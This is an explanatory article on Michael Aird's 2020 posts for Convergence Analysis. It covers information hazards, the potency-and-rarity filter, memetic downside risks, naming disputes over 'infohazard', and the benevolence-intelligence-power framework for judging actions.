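# Convergence Analysis in 2020: Michael Aird's research on information hazards, longtermist strategy and research priorities

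## Background: Convergence Analysis and Michael Aird's role in 2020

Convergence Analysis is a small research non-profit that Justin Shovelain and David Kristoffersson founded to study how humanity can reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In 2020 Michael Aird, a former schoolteacher who was new to the subject, wrote a series of posts for the group on two internet forums. In most of them he defines a concept that people in the field were already using, often loosely, distinguishes it from similar concepts and draws rules of thumb from it. One such concept is the "information hazard", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk that spreading true information causes harm or enables someone to cause it.

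### The movement and its vocabulary

Aird wrote mainly for people in or near effective altruism (EA), a social movement and field of research. Its members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time, and then act on the answer. EA took shape around 2010, and much of its early attention went to global poverty. A growing share of its money and staff later went to animal welfare and the long-term future.

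Much of the movement's reasoning relies on expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 10 lives, so on this measure it ranks above a project that is certain to save 5. If the first project also has a 2 percent chance of causing 600 deaths, its expected value falls by 12 lives, to minus 2. An unlikely side effect can therefore make a well-meant project worse than doing nothing. A good deal of Aird's work for Convergence is about such side effects, which he and his colleagues called downside risks.

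Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its defenders argue that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there could be vastly more of them, and that some actions today could change how their lives go. Critics mostly dispute the last claim, since hardly anyone can foresee an action's effects a century later. Others deny that we owe anything to people who may never exist. The 2020 posts were not meant to settle this debate. In *Crucial questions for longtermists*, written for Convergence Analysis, Aird assumed longtermism and mostly set moral questions aside. Some of the other posts are useful even to readers who reject longtermism, because leaking dangerous information is a bad idea on almost any moral view.

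Existential risk is central to longtermist thinking because extinction would cut off humanity's entire future. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent worldwide tyranny.

Aird (2020) pointed out in *What is existential security?* that even a very low risk per year practically guarantees a catastrophe at some point if it never falls. At a steady one in a thousand per year, the chance of getting through a thousand years is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent, and the chance of getting through ten thousand years is less than one in 20,000. Aird therefore described existential security, Ord's term for a place of safety, as a state in which the total risk across all time is low, which requires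 more than a few decades of low risk.

The posts appeared on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about how to reason well, and many of its regular users care about existential risk. The EA Forum is the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Authors can publish on either without peer review and often post the same text on both.

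Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and a post's karma is the weighted sum of its votes. Votes from users with a lot of karma count for more, and a post's karma affects how long it stays in view on the front page. Karma is a fair sign of how much regular users liked a post but weak evidence that the post is correct, and posts on fashionable subjects tend to score higher.

### The organisation in 2020

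In its March 2024 relaunch announcement, Convergence Analysis described its first phase, from 2017 to 2021, as joint research on existential risk strategy by Kristoffersson and Shovelain, with a changing group of collaborators. The founding date depends on what one counts as the start, since Shovelain had started an earlier version in 2015 and Kristoffersson became a co-founder in 2018.

Shovelain has a master's degree in computer science and had worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, two organisations close to the LessWrong community. Kristoffersson, whose forum profile lists him as chief executive, recalled that he and Shovelain had served together on the strategy team of the first AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to try research.

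The group's profile page on the donation site Every.org, *Convergence Analysis*, gives its core activity as building "stronger theoretical foundations for existential risk reduction through interdisciplinary basic research". The group called this strategy research, meaning research on which broad approaches to a goal are best, a level between research on values and research on tactics. Kristoffersson argued that the ideas around existential risk reduction had themselves come out of something he would call research, and that the field needed more work of that type. He granted that foundational research may take time to produce results.

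Convergence had very little money. In 2020 Shovelain and Kristoffersson were the only full-time members, and others worked part-time for a while. The group spent about $50,000 in 2019 and about $13,000 in 2020, planned to spend about $30,000 in 2021, and held about $37,000 in reserve. By comparison, Rethink Priorities (2020), a research organisation that advises funders and charities in the same movement, had 16 staff and expected to spend about $833,000 that year. Convergence's budget could pay for little beyond reading, thinking and writing. The group published some of its findings on the two forums and also advised outside bodies, including the investment firm Lionheart Ventures.

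### Aird before, during and after

On the EA Forum, Aird introduced himself as a researcher and writer with Convergence who had studied psychology, published a psychology paper, taught at a high school, and won a stand-up comedy award that he estimated about 30 people had heard of. He invited people to talk to him about moral uncertainty, information hazards and existential risk, but warned that he was not an expert on any of these and was "pretty new to the area". He asked for feedback on anything from small points of style to his choice of topics.

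Aird worked for Convergence part-time, mainly in the first half of 2020, though two of the larger posts came out in late July. By the end of the year he had moved to Rethink Priorities, which listed him as an associate researcher and one of five researchers it had hired in 2020. The organisation was restarting its longtermist research with three hires, including Aird. Its biography of him mentions earlier work for Convergence and for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London group that studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale.

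The notes to Hear This Idea's 2023 podcast episode *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk* also list the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, among the places where he did this kind of work. Aird later co-directed the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) until November 2023, and IAPS's *Michael Aird* lists his next post as a fellowship at the research organisation RAND.

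Aird thus wrote the Convergence posts at the very start of his research career. Some time later, he wrote in *MichaelA's Quick takes*, under his forum name MichaelA, that he still had only about six months of full-time academic research experience and about one year of longtermist research experience. This may help explain why he defines terms in the posts that a veteran would have assumed readers knew, and links to nearly everything he has read.

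### What came out, and who wrote it

Three publications make up the core of the work:

- **18 to 25 February 2020:** Convergence Analysis' *Information hazards and downside risks*, a "sequence" on LessWrong, which is that site's word for a set of posts meant for reading in order. It covers information hazards, their relation to other downside risks, and the harm that ideas can do as they change in the retelling.
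- **20 July 2020:** a post on the BIP framework, a way to judge actions by how they change the benevolence, intelligence and power of the people and institutions they affect.
- **29 July 2020:** *Crucial questions for longtermists*, a structured collection of questions whose answers could cause a major shift in which interventions or areas longtermists favour.

Many of the ideas in Aird's posts predate his time at Convergence, and many came from other people. At the end of *Crucial questions*, he wrote that the post and its linked documents were based partly on ideas and earlier writing by Shovelain and Kristoffersson. He also thanked Jesse Liptrap for work on an earlier draft and Siebe Rozendal for comments on another, and noted that the people he thanked did not necessarily endorse all of the post. The 2020 posts also drew on drafts or ideas from others, including Andrés Gómez Emilsson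 and Sara Haxhia.

In his introductory post on information hazards, Aird distinguished a "potential information hazard", where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, from an information hazard proper, where there is a real risk. When a reader praised this distinction, Aird replied that Kristoffersson had pushed him to attend to the general issue, though not in those words. The exchange fairly reflects how Aird worked with the founders, who gave him problems and pressed him on them, while he turned the ideas into writing that outsiders could understand.

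The pronouns are a rough guide to whether Aird was writing for himself or for Convergence. He wrote "I" in the introduction to information hazards, where he announced that Convergence would suggest rules of thumb in a later post. *Information hazards* (Aird, 2020), the later post, came out on 23 February and used "we". The advice was therefore the group's, while the summary of existing concepts was his. In the comment threads he marked his replies as his own views, so a "Convergence position" quoted from one of them is probably Aird's.

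### Why write summaries at all

Aird said he wrote Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* to clarify how the term was used. He explained that people who used it often failed to define it, many had understandably not read Bostrom's original 34-page paper, and some were misusing the term. In the EA Forum copy, he said the post "doesn't present any new ideas of my own".

That disclaimer covers only one introductory post. The practical post, published five days into the LessWrong sequence, offers a quick test for when a piece of information deserves serious worry, and the July post on benevolence, intelligence and power sets out its own framework. Both go beyond a summary of Bostrom, whether their ideas began with Aird, with Shovelain or in an old draft.

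*Crucial questions* addresses a similar problem on a larger scale. Aird wrote that thinking about longtermist strategy had grown a great deal over the 2010s but was scattered across articles, blogs, books, podcasts and videos. Authors used different terms for similar things, or left it unclear how their arguments fitted into a bigger picture. Newcomers found it hard to catch up and to form their own views. He intended the collection to help people think and communicate, and to serve as a kind of research agenda and a reading list.

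In an article comparing the main definitions of existential catastrophe, for example, Aird worried that Ord's, "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", could be read as *complete* destruction, and said he was inclined to insert "the vast majority of". If humanity survived for good but kept only a hundredth of its potential, that would plainly be an existential catastrophe on Aird's wording, but might not be on a strict reading of Ord's. Kristoffersson liked the article but thought that four extra words were not worth adding to a short, good definition. In another thread he agreed that "development" would be less ambiguous than "progress" in "differential progress" (advancing beneficial or protective developments relative to dangerous ones), but doubted that a summary post was the place to change the term.

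The group preferred to keep the vocabulary people already used, even where its own members saw flaws in it. That seems right for a summary, since readers can't use a private vocabulary with anyone else. The work is also hard to evaluate, because no experiment can refute a clarification. One can only check whether the distinctions sort real cases properly and whether other people adopt them.

Convergence relaunched in March 2024 as an institute for AI scenario planning and governance research, with a team of ten, because its leaders believed that the time left before very advanced AI had shortened. A year later, its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* reported nine staff and a 2024 budget of $950,000, about seventy times what the group had spent in 2020. The review also warned that the group's funding would run out in June 2025 and that it needed another $440,000 to operate through the end of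 the year.

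## Information hazards and harm from ideas that change as they spread

Aird took the term "information hazard" from *Information Hazards* (2011), in which Bostrom catalogued the ways that knowledge can do harm. Bostrom's definition covers the actual or possible spread of true information that either does harm by itself or could "enable some agent to cause harm". He left out false information because many of the ways it hurts people are obvious. He did not try to estimate how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

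Bostrom's catalogue has about thirty types, and Aird's explainer introduces the first three. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Once one country has exploded an atomic bomb, every other country knows that such a bomb can work, and a capable team can work out how to build one. An attention hazard arises when someone points to facts or ideas that are already public. An attacker has too many possible methods to investigate them all, but he can learn where to start from a loud public debate about defending against viral weapons.

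Aird spent most of his explainer for Convergence Analysis on misreadings of the term "information hazard". Some people used it only for facts that hurt whoever learns them, such as a spoiler for a novel. Aird wrote that these are only a subset of information hazards, and that the cases most worth worrying about hurt other people. He also stressed that an information hazard is a risk of harm, not harm itself. A paper on a plausibly dangerous technology creates an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe, much as pulling the trigger in Russian roulette is dangerous even when the chamber is empty.

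Aird gives the vaguer cases a separate label, "potential information hazard", which keeps the main term from covering all of biology. The reader who praised this label had been wondering whether all basic research would count. He or she suggested to Convergence Analysis that one might try to measure how far a piece of research is from any concrete risk, but nobody in the thread proposed a way to do it.

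In the LessWrong comments, Aird added a point he had not thought through when he wrote the post. He takes an information hazard to be a risk of some notable harm, even though the information may still do more good than harm overall. Someone can therefore call a paper an information hazard and still publish it without contradiction. Bostrom's usage is slightly narrower because it excludes rightful harm. For example, if the police learn where a criminal is hiding, that is a hazard only from the criminal's point of view.

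### A map of effects

Two days after the explainer appeared on LessWrong, Aird published a post that deals with points of view more systematically. It classifies an action's possible effects by whether the analyst judges them positive or negative and whether the person acting intended them. The two people may differ, as when a terrorist intends deaths that the analyst considers negative. An effect can also be foreseen but unintended, as when a government introduces mass surveillance to prevent catastrophes, knowing that it could lead to tyranny.

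Aird roughly defines a downside risk as a possible bad effect of something that does good on balance, or that people expected or meant to do good. Such effects are unintended, whereas the harm from information hazards can be intended or unintended. For example, a physicist may publish a result without thinking of weapons, or may give it to an army hoping the army will use it.

Aird's worked example is a computer science student who is deciding whether to become an AI safety researcher:

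| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | Progress towards safe advanced AI; a good salary, part of which the student can donate | None |
| **Unintended** | Interesting conversations; better medical diagnosis and cleaner energy, if the research also makes AI more capable | Faster progress towards unsafe AI, if the research also makes AI more capable |

The entry at the bottom right is both a downside risk and an information hazard, since the harm would come from true findings. Aird thought this harm could be large enough to make the whole career a mistake. Even if it isn't, a student who foresees it can pick a research topic less likely to speed up AI in general and can watch for signs that the harm is happening.

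The map doesn't show how large or likely the effects are, so the student can't decide what to do from it alone. Aird conceded in a footnote that the map also fits the definition of a downside risk imperfectly, though he reasonably treated this as a curiosity. For example, terrorists might injure a few people and, in doing so, give the police the evidence to arrest their whole network. The injuries would be a negative effect of something that turned out well overall, yet the terrorists intended them.

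### Potency and counterfactual rarity

Weighing the dangers of every fact before sharing it would take too much time, so the post of 23 February offers a quick filter. Aird and Shovelain based the post on an earlier text by Shovelain and Gómez Emilsson, and meant the filter mainly for people who study, or often think about, advanced technologies or catastrophic risks.

The filter's first step is to judge the information's potency, which is how many people it could affect, how strongly and for how long. What someone ate for breakfast has almost no potency, so it needs no further assessment. If the information is potent, the next step is to judge its counterfactual rarity, meaning how few other people already have it or would soon get it anyway. Information is rarer when reaching it takes specialist knowledge or a counterintuitive step, and less rare when many people have a strong incentive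 to find it.

The knowledge that nuclear weapons are possible is potent, but everyone has it. Hiding it would achieve nothing, because it is no longer the hard part of building a bomb. In such cases, Aird and Shovelain recommend "implementation-related responses", which limit what people can do with the information, such as controls on uranium. A new way to engineer a virus would be both potent and rare. Whoever finds one should think carefully about the danger and consider "information-related responses", which limit or shape how the information is developed and spread. A scientist might drop the line of research, or push for a review before anyone carries it out.

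Aird and Shovelain write in their conclusion that there is no need to worry if the answer to both questions is no. That leaves out information that is rare but trivial. The breakfast example covers that case, since hardly anybody knows what a stranger ate this morning and it doesn't matter.

For information that passes both tests, Aird and Shovelain list responses in rough order from mild to drastic. A researcher can go ahead if the risks look small next to the benefits. Otherwise, the researcher can take more time to think, explain the finding in a way that makes misuse less likely, release only part of it, or show it only to selected people. More drastic responses are to drop the work, watch for others who may be close to the same discovery, and make it less likely that they get there. Developing countermeasures and improving the groups that may use the information fit both categories.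 Aird and Shovelain acknowledge that they give little guidance on which response suits which case.

Some researchers now routinely hold back in this way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), those who study whether AI systems help people make biological or chemical weapons often test the systems on similar but harmless procedures. They do this partly because of legal limits and partly because the results could be dangerous. These tests provide weaker evidence about whether the systems would help someone make a weapon.

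Biosecurity researchers Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) had already advised scientists, in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, to assess hazards before doing the work, to consider how much the results would help good and bad actors, and to publish in whatever way most disadvantages the bad ones. Potency and rarity don't capture the difference between helping good and bad actors, since a vaccine recipe and a weapon recipe could score equally on both. A researcher can therefore use the filter only to decide when to start thinking about hazards.

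### Two hard cases for the filter

Attention hazards are hard to handle with the filter because the information is public by definition. Someone who asks whether a fact is rare will answer no and turn to implementation, but Bostrom had warned against assuming that further discussion of a public idea can do no harm. The biologist Kevin Esvelt deliberately left out citations in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, arguing that each link to a public hazard looks almost harmless but that together the links put dangerous technical details within everyone's reach.

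Information hazards can also arise in subjects unrelated to weapons. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026) is about the ethics of studying a huge public archive of scientific papers, whose files can contain sensitive information. Anyone could in principle have found this information, but it was hard to find among millions of files, and an automated search turns it into a list. A study that warns of the exposure can also lead people with bad intentions to it.

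Aird and Shovelain saw this difficulty. In a footnote, they suggest comparing the information with known types of hazard, either instead of using the filter or as well. Their example is an author who remembers attention hazards and asks whether an article might bring something to the wrong people's notice. This is a good answer and belonged in the main text. The filter can also handle such cases if one asks how rare it is to know the fact's significance, rather than the fact itself. Everyone may know that a technology exists while very few realise that it is the best one for an attacker.

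*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models can bring people with little biological training up to expert level or beyond on the tasks tested. Its impact statement calls the paper a potential attention hazard because it could draw attention to this capability. The researchers published it anyway to give people in biosecurity early warning, but they aggregated the results and left out operational detail. The 2020 list calls this option sharing a subset of the information.

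The other hard case is a person who misjudges how rare an idea is. Specialists can easily assume an idea is obvious because all their colleagues know it, and then publish it to people who don't. The opposite mistake, thinking an idea is rarer than it is, is also common. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017), Critch, an AI safety researcher, recalled that around 2010 some of his friends were sure nobody in government would see the importance of superintelligence within a decade. They almost persuaded him, and he was later surprised to find Barack Obama discussing it in an interview.

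A comment under the practical post quotes Critch's remedy. He compared a possibly dangerous idea to a new software feature that might crash the network, which engineers release to a few users first. He advised telling three trusted people who reason well about extinction risk, letting them look for problems over a few days, and gradually telling more people until the idea proves safe or the group has a plan. Critch thought even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe was enough reason to do this. If 100 people each take an independent 1 percent risk, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100).

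The slow rollout provides outside evidence of how rare the idea is, which the filter lacks. If two of the three friends have already had the idea, it isn't rare. But three friends from the same field may share the same blind spots, and each new person told could leak the idea. Going slowly still leaves the option of publishing later, whereas publishing can't be undone.

Another commenter recommended borrowing from military practice, which uses operational security (OPSEC) for plans that lose most of their value to an enemy once the operation is over, and classification for information that stays harmful for years. The commenter admitted that the full system would be burdensome for any group smaller than the Manhattan Project, but thought that a research group could agree on fixed handling rules for each level of sensitivity and appoint one person to decide each document's level, so that nobody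 else would have to.

Secrecy can also go wrong. *Can Knowledge Hurt You?*, Liu and Writer's script for a video released in February 2025, describes how the United States published a general account of its atomic bomb project in 1945, then cut a few sentences from the next edition. These described an effect that had nearly stopped the reactors from working. Soviet researchers noticed the cut and concluded that the effect mattered. Decades later, the US military kept a material for fusion weapons so secret that it forgot how to make the material, and its engineers needed years to work it out again.

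### Memetic downside risks

In all these cases the information stays the same and the danger comes from who gets it. The last post in the February sequence deals with ideas that change as they spread. Aird wrote it for Convergence Analysis from an earlier text by Gómez Emilsson and Shovelain. The post defines memetic downside risks as risks of unintended harm from how ideas evolve through replication, mutation and selection. "Memetic" comes from "meme" in its older sense of a unit of culture that people copy from one another.

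The main example is "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate more. The career advice charity 80,000 Hours popularised the idea and, by its own account, always thought that only a minority of people should do it. As people repeated the advice (replication), some dropped the qualifications (mutation). Journalists preferred the blunter version and readers remembered it better (selection). The charity became known mainly for advice it meant for a minority, and it believes this put off people who would otherwise have been interested.

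Aird expected ideas to drift in four directions as they spread. Simpler versions are easier to remember and pass on. More salient versions, especially frightening ones, get more attention. More useful versions spread because people want them. This is nearly always good, but better research methods also speed up the development of dangerous technology. Versions that only seem useful can spread too. A report that a drug definitely cures cancer will spread further than one that mentions the small, unrepresentative sample, and money may then go to the wrong drug. Ideas also change at random, as in a game of telephone.

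Memetic downside risks overlap with information hazards, but neither category contains the other. Alternative medicine may owe some of its popularity to claims that are simpler and more impressive than those of ordinary medicine. If so, the harm comes from how ideas evolve, but it is not an information hazard because the claims are false. A pathogen's genetic sequence is an information hazard in the hands of someone who means to use it, even if that person never passes it on and the information never evolves. Both categories would apply if an engineer published a long account of a weakness in a type of lock along with the remedy, and readers repeated only the weakness. The information they repeated would be true, but selection would have removed the remedy that made it safe.

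Most of the practical advice comes from elsewhere. Aird suggested adapting the potency and rarity filter and pointed to the example of the Centre for Effective Altruism. After the trouble over earning to give, the Centre relied less on mass media and more on academic publications and conversations in person. Aird called many of the post's claims "somewhat speculative" and asked others to study how often ideas drift in each direction and how often that does harm. He also accepted that his post was open, to some extent, to two standard complaints about memetics: that it restates common sense and that it lacks evidence. The earning to give story is plausible, but it is one case and rests largely on the charity's own account of its reputation.

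### The disputes over names

The title "Memetic downside risks" was a second choice. On 2 February 2020 the blogger eukaryote proposed "memetic hazard" for information that harms the person who knows it. Aird objected that the phrase suggested something broader, and mentioned that Convergence was about to publish a post using it in that sense. Eukaryote switched to "cognitohazard", a word from the online horror fiction project SCP Foundation.

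Will Bradshaw, who had been working on information hazards for some time, then objected to Convergence's plan. He argued that people already used "memetic hazard" for harm to the knower, and that a second meaning would leave everyone explaining the difference for years. He compared the potential confusion to that between the Council of Europe, the Council of the European Union and the European Council, which are three different bodies. He also doubted that anyone needed a term covering both true and false harmful information, since most people already agree that falsehoods are bad.

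Aird still found his own usage more intuitive, but he accepted that the other was better established than he had thought. He also wanted a term that stressed mutation and selection as well as harm. The post published on 25 February used "memetic downside risks" and thanked Bradshaw for comments on earlier drafts. The discussion also improved the explainer. Aird credited Bradshaw and eukaryote with showing him that it should mention harm to the knower as a subset.

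In July 2022 Yudkowsky reopened the question on LessWrong. He wanted to reserve "infohazard", the usual short form, for information that a person would rather not hear, such as a spoiler. A cheap recipe for nuclear weapons is different, because knowing it might benefit the individual, but society would prefer that nobody knew it. Yudkowsky worried that the slightly mystical connotations of the first kind would carry over to the second, which is closer to ordinary secrecy. He settled on "exfohazard" for the second kind, adapting a commenter's joke about an "outfohazard".

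Commenters replied that Bostrom's paper had already defined the word, that a new definition would only confuse people, and that the socially dangerous kind was more important and more often discussed. Almost six months later, one of them reported that most people still used the word in the old way.

Some AI alignment researchers adopted "exfohazard". Thane Ruthenis used it in *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* (2023) for information that is harmless to an individual but dangerous once widely known. Liu and Writer also use it in their video script, but as one type of infohazard, so Bostrom's word remains the general term. LessWrong's tag page keeps Bostrom's definition, and so do academics outside the forum. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) cites him when it applies his term to accurate but harmful output from language models.

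The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a small error when it describes information hazards as information that may be harmful to share, because the hazard is the risk, not the information. Aird had corrected a similar sentence in the EA Forum's wiki entry, *Information hazard*, noting that it misleads in the case of attention hazards, where the fact may be harmless until someone draws attention to it.

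Several of Yudkowsky's commenters worried less about confusion than about abuse. An organisation that has made an embarrassing mistake could call it an infohazard and ask its members to keep quiet for the common good. Bostrom's definition makes this easy because it covers harm to anyone, including the people who made the mistake. One commenter suggested treating any unexplained use of the word as a sign that the speaker wants something suppressed. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a more formal safeguard, with four levels of disclosure and a procedure for adjudicating infohazards, so that a researcher could not justify secrecy just by using the word.

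## Judging actions by actors' benevolence, intelligence and power

*Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power* (Aird and Shovelain, 2020) suggests judging an action by how it changes these three traits in the actors it affects, which can be people, companies, governments or humanity as a whole. This BIP framework covers a wider class of decisions than the potency and rarity filter, which is for people who hold dangerous information. It can be used when starting an organisation, choosing a career or donating more than a thousand dollars, for example. The framework works best for actions that influence what other people do, so it suits a blog post that changes what biotechnology researchers work on better than the design of a vaccine.

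### The three factors

Benevolence is how well an actor's moral beliefs or values fit the goal of improving the expected value of the long-term future. This differs from the ordinary sense of kindness. A kind grandfather who never thinks about anyone born after his grandchildren would score below a cold official who gives every generation equal weight. Aird and Shovelain put a completely impartial altruist at the top of the scale, a typical person in the middle, and terrorists, dictators and sadists at the bottom. Only basic values count, so two people who sincerely want to help future generations can be equally benevolent even if one works on existential risk and the other campaigns against nuclear power, the post's example of a misguided plan.

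Those two people differ in intelligence, which here means any intellectual abilities or factual beliefs that help an actor make and carry out plans in line with its values. This is much broader than IQ because it includes knowledge, forecasting skill and the ability to coordinate with others. Someone who reads an accurate briefing on nuclear power becomes more intelligent in this sense.

Power is any other ability or resource that helps an actor carry out its plans, such as money, political office, physical force or persuasiveness. This definition includes even physical stamina, whereas in everyday speech power usually means control over other people.

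Aird and Shovelain split an actor's capability into intelligence and power because intelligence can change which plan the actor chooses, while power mostly affects how far the actor gets with it. They imagine the leader of a group on an island with a lush forest and a pit of lava. If she means well but is walking towards the lava, better knowledge of the island may make her turn around, while more food and charisma will only help her bring everyone to the lava. The separation isn't perfect, because an actor can use power to gain intelligence, as when a rich foundation hires analysts.

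### Differential progress

The framework draws partly on the idea of differential progress. In 2002 Bostrom argued that people can't reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential but can influence the order in which technologies arrive. He recommended speeding up beneficial technologies, especially those that protect against other technologies, and slowing down dangerous ones. In biotechnology, that means having vaccines and diagnostics before weapons. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later extended the advice to intellectual progress in general, including philosophy.

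Aird's own post on the subject, published on 24 April 2020 according to the EA Forum's topic page *differential progress*, proposed an even wider category: any lasting change that raises or lowers risk, intellectual or not. The spread of democracy and the spread of nationalism might be examples, though Aird took no position on whether either affects risk.

A reader objected that people learn something in nearly every social change, so all progress would seem to be intellectual. Aird answered that a change counts as intellectual progress only if the learning helped cause it. If he teaches someone how democracy works and that person then supports it, this is intellectual progress because the new knowledge was a necessary step. If he persuades the person with a rousing speech, the listener may also learn that Aird is a good speaker, but this is not intellectual progress because that knowledge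 did not cause the change of mind. The reader said this solved the problem.

Differential progress is not the same as doing good. Giving out bed nets against malaria may be excellent even if it has no effect on catastrophic risks. Delaying a very slightly risky technology that would greatly improve people's lives may be a mistake, even though it reduces risk.

Differential progress and the BIP framework both give reasons to doubt that more knowledge and more wealth are always good. Differential progress is about what to advance, so someone using it to assess a biotechnology course would check whether the material is more useful for defence than for attack. Someone using the BIP framework, which is mostly about whom to help, would look at who has enrolled.

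### Ranking, thresholds and interactions

Aird and Shovelain list nine implications of their framework, which fit into a small table:

| Increase in | Usually good if the actor is | Possibly harmful if the actor is | Effect is larger if the actor is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Anyone | Hardly ever harmful | More intelligent or more powerful |
| Intelligence | Benevolent enough | Below a threshold of benevolence | More powerful |
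| Power | Benevolent and intelligent enough | Below a threshold combination of the two | More intelligent |

Benevolence is therefore the safest of the three to increase, followed by intelligence and then power. Briefing policymakers on emerging technologies is probably good if they want to benefit all countries and generations, but may be bad if they are nationalistic or short-sighted. Helping a well-meaning politician into office is good if she understands the risks of new technology, but may be bad if she thinks that helping future generations means speeding up technology as much as possible.

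Nobody knows where the thresholds lie, and Aird and Shovelain expect them to vary with the type of intelligence or power. It might be safe to teach a merely self-interested army about global priorities research (the study of which problems matter most), but not about biotechnology.

The interactions in the last column affect whom to approach. Persuading a millionaire or a doctoral student in bioengineering to care about future generations does more good than persuading someone with fewer skills and resources. This is a reason to recruit talented and successful people into effective altruism, although the post mentions the downside of being, or seeming, elitist. For the same reason, funders should be most careful with applicants who may have harmful goals and are also clever or well connected.

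The post illustrates this with two graphs, coloured from red for a worse expected future to green for a better one. In one, benevolence increases from left to right and intelligence from bottom to top. Arrows show which changes in an actor would be beneficial, and longer arrows mean larger benefits. No arrow points left, because more benevolence is never harmful. On the left, where actors are malevolent, the arrows point down towards less intelligence, and on the right they point up. The arrows get longer towards the top.

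The other graph is mathematically identical but has different labels. Its vertical axis is power, and its horizontal axis is a "combination of benevolence and intelligence". Aird and Shovelain decline to define this combination precisely, which can make the graph misleading. If a sadist becomes more intelligent by studying chemistry, and that raises the combination, he moves to the right and the arrows would show an improvement. To avoid this, the combination would have to fall when a bad actor becomes more intelligent.

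A formula that does not appear in the post can illustrate its graph of benevolence and intelligence. Let value = (B − 4) × I, where B is benevolence, I is intelligence and 4 is the threshold. One more unit of intelligence changes the value by −2 if B = 2 and by +3 if B = 7. One more unit of benevolence adds 5 when I = 5 and 10 when I = 10.

The formula leaves out power, the cost of each change, and the differences between kinds of knowledge. It also doesn't account for well-meaning actors who do harm through mistaken plans, because the value can't be negative once B is above 4, however low I is.

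### When more benevolence does harm

Aird and Shovelain say that making an actor more benevolent will very rarely make the future worse, even if the actor has little intelligence or power. Their own island example casts doubt on this. A leader who mistakes the lava for the forest may never set out if she doesn't much care where her group ends up, but if she starts to care, she will lead everyone into the lava.

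The same can happen in politics. Suppose a minister wrongly believes that future generations need the fastest possible technological progress, but spends only a tenth of his time promoting it because he cares more about his career. He then becomes an altruist and spends six tenths of his time on it. If each hour does the same damage, he now does six times as much damage.

The original claim may well hold on average across many actors, since an altruist has a reason to check whether a plan works and to drop it if it doesn't, whereas a careerist may not mind either way. In a footnote, Aird and Shovelain also suggest that taking moral uncertainty seriously might be part of benevolence, so that benevolent people would think harder about their values. But the minister's values are fine, and his mistake is about facts. The claim is too strong for someone firmly committed to a bad plan who has the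 means to carry it out. Benevolence therefore also needs a threshold of intelligence, and some arrows near the bottom of the graph should point left.

History offers some support, but no clean test. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. Its marks include moral and factual certainty, but also dividing humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", so most fanatics would score low on benevolence anyway. A commenter on the EA Forum version came closer to the case of the minister, arguing that danger can also come from confident, seemingly rational worldviews whose followers consider them benevolent. The commenter's example was the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in 1965–66, with Western encouragement and intelligence support. It is very doubtful that the people responsible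 were benevolent in Aird and Shovelain's sense.

### Recognising bad actors

Aird and Shovelain refer readers to *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* for the dangers at the bottom of the scale. In that paper, Althaus and Baumann define malevolence by four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They argue that people with high levels of these traits often rise to power, as Hitler, Stalin and Mao did, and could do permanent damage if they controlled advanced technology. They admit that the evidence linking such leaders to long-term risks is fairly weak and that extremist ideologies have plausibly mattered more than personality.

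Malevolence in this sense is narrower than a lack of benevolence. An official who is indifferent to future generations may fall below the BIP threshold without being a narcissist or a sadist. Althaus and Baumann think many of the world's biggest problems come mainly from incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures of coordination. Most of these would count as low intelligence in the BIP framework, which is a reason to treat intelligence as a separate factor.

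The framework's users also have to work out how benevolent an actor is, which Althaus and Baumann show can be hard. The most dangerous people have good self-control, avoid criminal convictions and can lie on a personality questionnaire. Harry Truman, for example, believed that Stalin would stand by his agreements. Althaus and Baumann want tests that are hard to cheat, perhaps using brain imaging, but they warn that a government could misuse such tests to brand its opponents as psychopaths. Aird and Shovelain, by contrast, suggest looking for signs of altruism in a scholarship applicant's cover letter or past activities, although a manipulative applicant would fake those signs in the cover letter.

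### Shulman, Schubert and tools that favour the truth

One way around this difficulty is to spread tools that are more useful to people who are right, whoever they are. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, suggested this the day after the post appeared. He noted that people tend to use "power" to mean a flexible ability to pursue any goal, whereas many resources help mainly with particular goals or reward competence. Reproducible science gives prestige to scientists who get real results, but its norms make it harder for them to use that prestige to push pseudoscience. Democracy gives power to people who can win elections but limits them to what voters will accept. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, may gain a lot of influence over donors but couldn't persuade most of them to fund a charity that had failed in good trials. Shulman wanted altruists to give special weight to tools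 that favour correct views, such as science, debate and betting.

The post lists Stefan Schubert's talk on obstacles to doing good among related work. Schubert drew the practical conclusion that one could build structures, norms and practices that help anyone do good effectively, either instead of or as well as giving flexible power to supposedly benevolent and intelligent actors.

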